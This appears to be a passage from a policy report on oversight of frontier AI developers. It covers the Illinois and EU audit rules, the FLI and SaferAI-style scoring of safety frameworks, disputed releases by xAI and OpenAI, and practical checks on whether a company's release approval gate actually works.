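Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a third state law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The whistleblower and state disclosure rules start on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a framework start on 1 January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

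The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed act, requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year and give it all the material it reasonably needs, without redactions. The auditor reports any material departures from the law's requirements and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the framework. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

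The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the audit tests companies against their own standards, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

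According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a draft of SB 53 also required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law doesn't include the requirement.

As of December 2026, none of these laws has a requirement in force for independent compliance audits of frontier developers, or makes a developer wait for an auditor's or official's approval before releasing a model. New York will bar a large developer from operating there without a current disclosure statement, but the statement is a registration that covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office doesn't evaluate the model.

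The US Commerce Department nevertheless ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026, under an export-control directive that cited national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. Federal officials can therefore strongly influence a particular launch, but companies can't prepare for their decisions because no one has published the criteria.

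### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. If a company built a loan-scoring system on Heron, it would need a quality-management system with written procedures for design, testing, risk management, record-keeping and incident reports. It would also have to state which managers and staff are responsible for each part. After the sale, the company would need a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance, and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and the most severe disruptions.

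These rules require the provider to complete a conformity assessment before sale. For most of the uses that the Act lists, the provider carries out the assessment itself. An outside body does so for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already need outside approval.

Under the Act, most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety laws already cover. The rules that most resemble traditional product safety will take effect later than those for frontier models.

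### What two assessments measured

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent every company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and FLI averaged the results. No company scored above a C+. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

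Three of the four indicators in FLI's "Governance and Accountability" grade concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure. FLI covers who can stop a release mainly under a separate heading, "Safety Frameworks".

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored only what twelve companies had written in their frameworks. It used 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas, one of which was risk governance. The governance criteria covered who makes decisions, who advises and challenges the decision-makers, what auditors and the board do, how the company encourages staff to take risk seriously, and what it discloses. A framework scored zero on a criterion it didn't mention, 50 per cent for a moderate treatment with important gaps, and 100 per cent for an exemplary one.

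| Company | FLI: governance and accountability | FLI: safety frameworks | Stelling and colleagues: risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B- | 49% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | 12% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 15% |
| xAI | F | D | 16% |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | Not scored |
| Z.ai | F | D- | Not scored |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Not scored |
| Mistral | F | F | Not scored |

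Among the companies that FLI didn't grade, G42 scored 38 per cent for risk governance, Microsoft 25, NVIDIA 23, Amazon 21, Naver 18, Magic 10 and Cohere 7. The median for all twelve was 20 per cent.

Stelling and colleagues checked whether the twelve companies had an executive dedicated to risk. Only Anthropic documented such a post in detail, and eight companies scored zero. Seven scored zero on internal audit. But a company that copied its competitors' best provision on each subject would score 75 per cent for risk governance, the highest such figure in the four areas. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from companies not adopting arrangements that already exist, rather than from difficulty in inventing them.

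FLI's experts reached similar conclusions about who decides. FLI wants OpenAI to end leadership's power to overrule its safety advisers and to assess the risks of internal use before most staff have access to a model. OpenAI had disclosed that some external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. FLI wants Google DeepMind to clarify who has the final say, appoint an executive risk officer and commission independent audits. It recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones, that Meta set up audits of its framework, and that xAI tie its thresholds to release decisions. It also recommends that the four lowest-graded companies without frameworks publish them.

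Both assessments have weaknesses that affect particular scores. Stelling and colleagues did their assessment at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came second for risk governance. Their criteria come from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, and Campos and Papadatos also helped write the assessment. It scored Anthropic on its May 2025 policy, which Anthropic has since largely replaced. FLI counts whether a company answered FLI's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, but these are weak evidence of how the company releases models. FLI's evidence also predates OpenAI's July reorganisation and the attack on Hugging Face.

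The more basic problem is that both assessments mostly grade documents. Suppose Heron's developer publishes an excellent framework but its approver signs off on every release, while a competitor publishes two vague pages but has refused three releases. Heron's developer would score higher with Stelling and colleagues, who acknowledge that they can't tell such cases apart without independent audits. They also give credit for having a process without judging its quality. FLI also considers incidents, test results and press investigations, but it too has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

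FLI's reviewers thought that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies. They were most critical of Meta, which had a reasonable written policy but had enforced an agreement barring a person from criticising the company.

### Alleged breaches

Stelling and colleagues name six companies, including Mistral, that committed at or after the Seoul summit to publishing a framework but hadn't done so. Mistral has also signed the EU Code, which requires a framework. It could be complying with the Code without having published one, because the full text goes to the AI Office and a company has to publish a summary only in some circumstances. But the public can't check whether Mistral has written a framework.

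xAI's case involved a particular release. It had promised in a draft framework to share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. The draft had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber evaluations, and the final framework, which xAI published in August, no longer contained them. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of the result, but it is exactly the sequence that an auditor should ask about. California's law wasn't yet in force, so no state could have fined the company under it.

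The first prominent allegation under that law came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and its framework called for safeguards against a model's own misalignment at that level. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI hadn't put those safeguards in place.

OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model had both High cyber ability and the ability to work alone for long periods. It didn't believe GPT-5.3-Codex had the second. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, which left the dispute without a public ruling.

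OpenAI's reading may well be what its staff intended. But if a company can wait until after a release to explain what an ambiguous sentence means, the sentence did little to restrict the release. A regulator could reduce this problem without setting its own safety standards. It could ask each developer to state before a launch which safeguards its framework requires for that model and where the evidence for each one is. Heron's developer could write such a list in an afternoon, and any disagreement about the wording would come up while there was still time to act on it.

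### How to tell a working gate from a formality

A board member or regulator can learn more from a company's dated records than from its framework. The easiest record to ask for is the list of refusals and delays. Suppose one release candidate in ten has a fault that ought to stop it. An approval gate that caught every such fault would still approve ten candidates in a row about 35 per cent of the time, so a short run of approvals proves little. It would approve thirty in a row only about 4 per cent of the time. If a company has made thirty releases without a refusal, either its models are unusually good or the gate isn't stopping faulty ones.

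The list should include candidates that the research team withdrew before the meeting, because a strict gate discourages people from submitting weak models. It should also record what the company lost through each refusal or delay. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra matters a good deal because the company had planned to launch the model within weeks. Postponing an unscheduled product would matter very little.

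The time between evidence and decision is harder to misrepresent. For each release, the company should record when the approver received the complete evidence package, when the approver signed, and when the company fixed the launch date. If a 200-page package arrives at six in the evening and the approver signs at nine the next morning, reading it at two minutes a page would have taken almost seven of the 15 hours. The approver might have relied on a good summary, but then the board member should ask who wrote it. A pattern across releases is stronger evidence than a single case. If packages grow from 80 to 200 pages while the usual time between receipt and signature falls from nine days to two, somebody has probably begun to treat the signature as a step in the launch plan.

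A fast decision can still be a good one. An approver who has followed the tests for a month may need only a day at the end, and approving an urgent repair may take less. To check whether the approver weighed the evidence, the board member can ask them to say, without notes, what the worst finding was and what would have changed the decision. An approver who did should be able to answer within a minute.

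To find criteria that changed after the results arrived, the board member needs the criteria's version history and the dates of the tests. Tests have faults, so a change isn't suspicious in itself. The direction of the changes matters more. If each change were equally likely to tighten or loosen a criterion, at least seven out of eight changes would be loosening only about 3.5 per cent of the time. A company with that record should explain each change separately. The public version of a framework won't be enough for this check, because a company can change a test's pass mark in an internal document without changing the framework.

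Overrides need reasons that could turn out to be wrong. "The benefits outweigh the risks" could be said of any model. A quick test is to swap in another model's name and see whether the reason still makes sense. A better entry would say that the approver expected fewer than 15 successful attacks in thirty days because the filter covers every route, and that the approval would end if the number went higher. Anyone could then compare that prediction with what happened a month later. The board member should also check that the reply addresses the dissent. If two reviewers asked for tests of attacks spread over several messages, a paragraph about the filter's average performance doesn't address their request.

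Audit findings show whether the company repairs known faults in its gate. The usual measure, the share of findings closed, can mislead. Suppose Heron's auditors made 40 findings last year and management reports that it has closed 36, or 90 per cent. The auditors retested the repairs for 20 of these. Managers declared another ten complete without a retest and closed the other six by accepting the risk. Only half of the 40 findings have a confirmed repair, and the four still open may be the most serious. The board should therefore see each finding's age and severity, and only the auditors should be able to close one. If a manager accepts a risk instead of repairing the fault, the finding should stay on the list with the manager's name and an expiry date.

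Regulators can already obtain some of these records. Signatories to the EU Code must keep track of the key decisions in their risk management and show them to the AI Office on request. New York's act doesn't require such records, but its new office may adopt rules that require more reporting, and could ask every large developer for the dates of its evidence packages, signatures and launches. In Illinois, auditors will assess internal controls starting in 2028 and could ask for the same dates. A company that starts recording these dates only when audits begin won't have them for its earlier releases.
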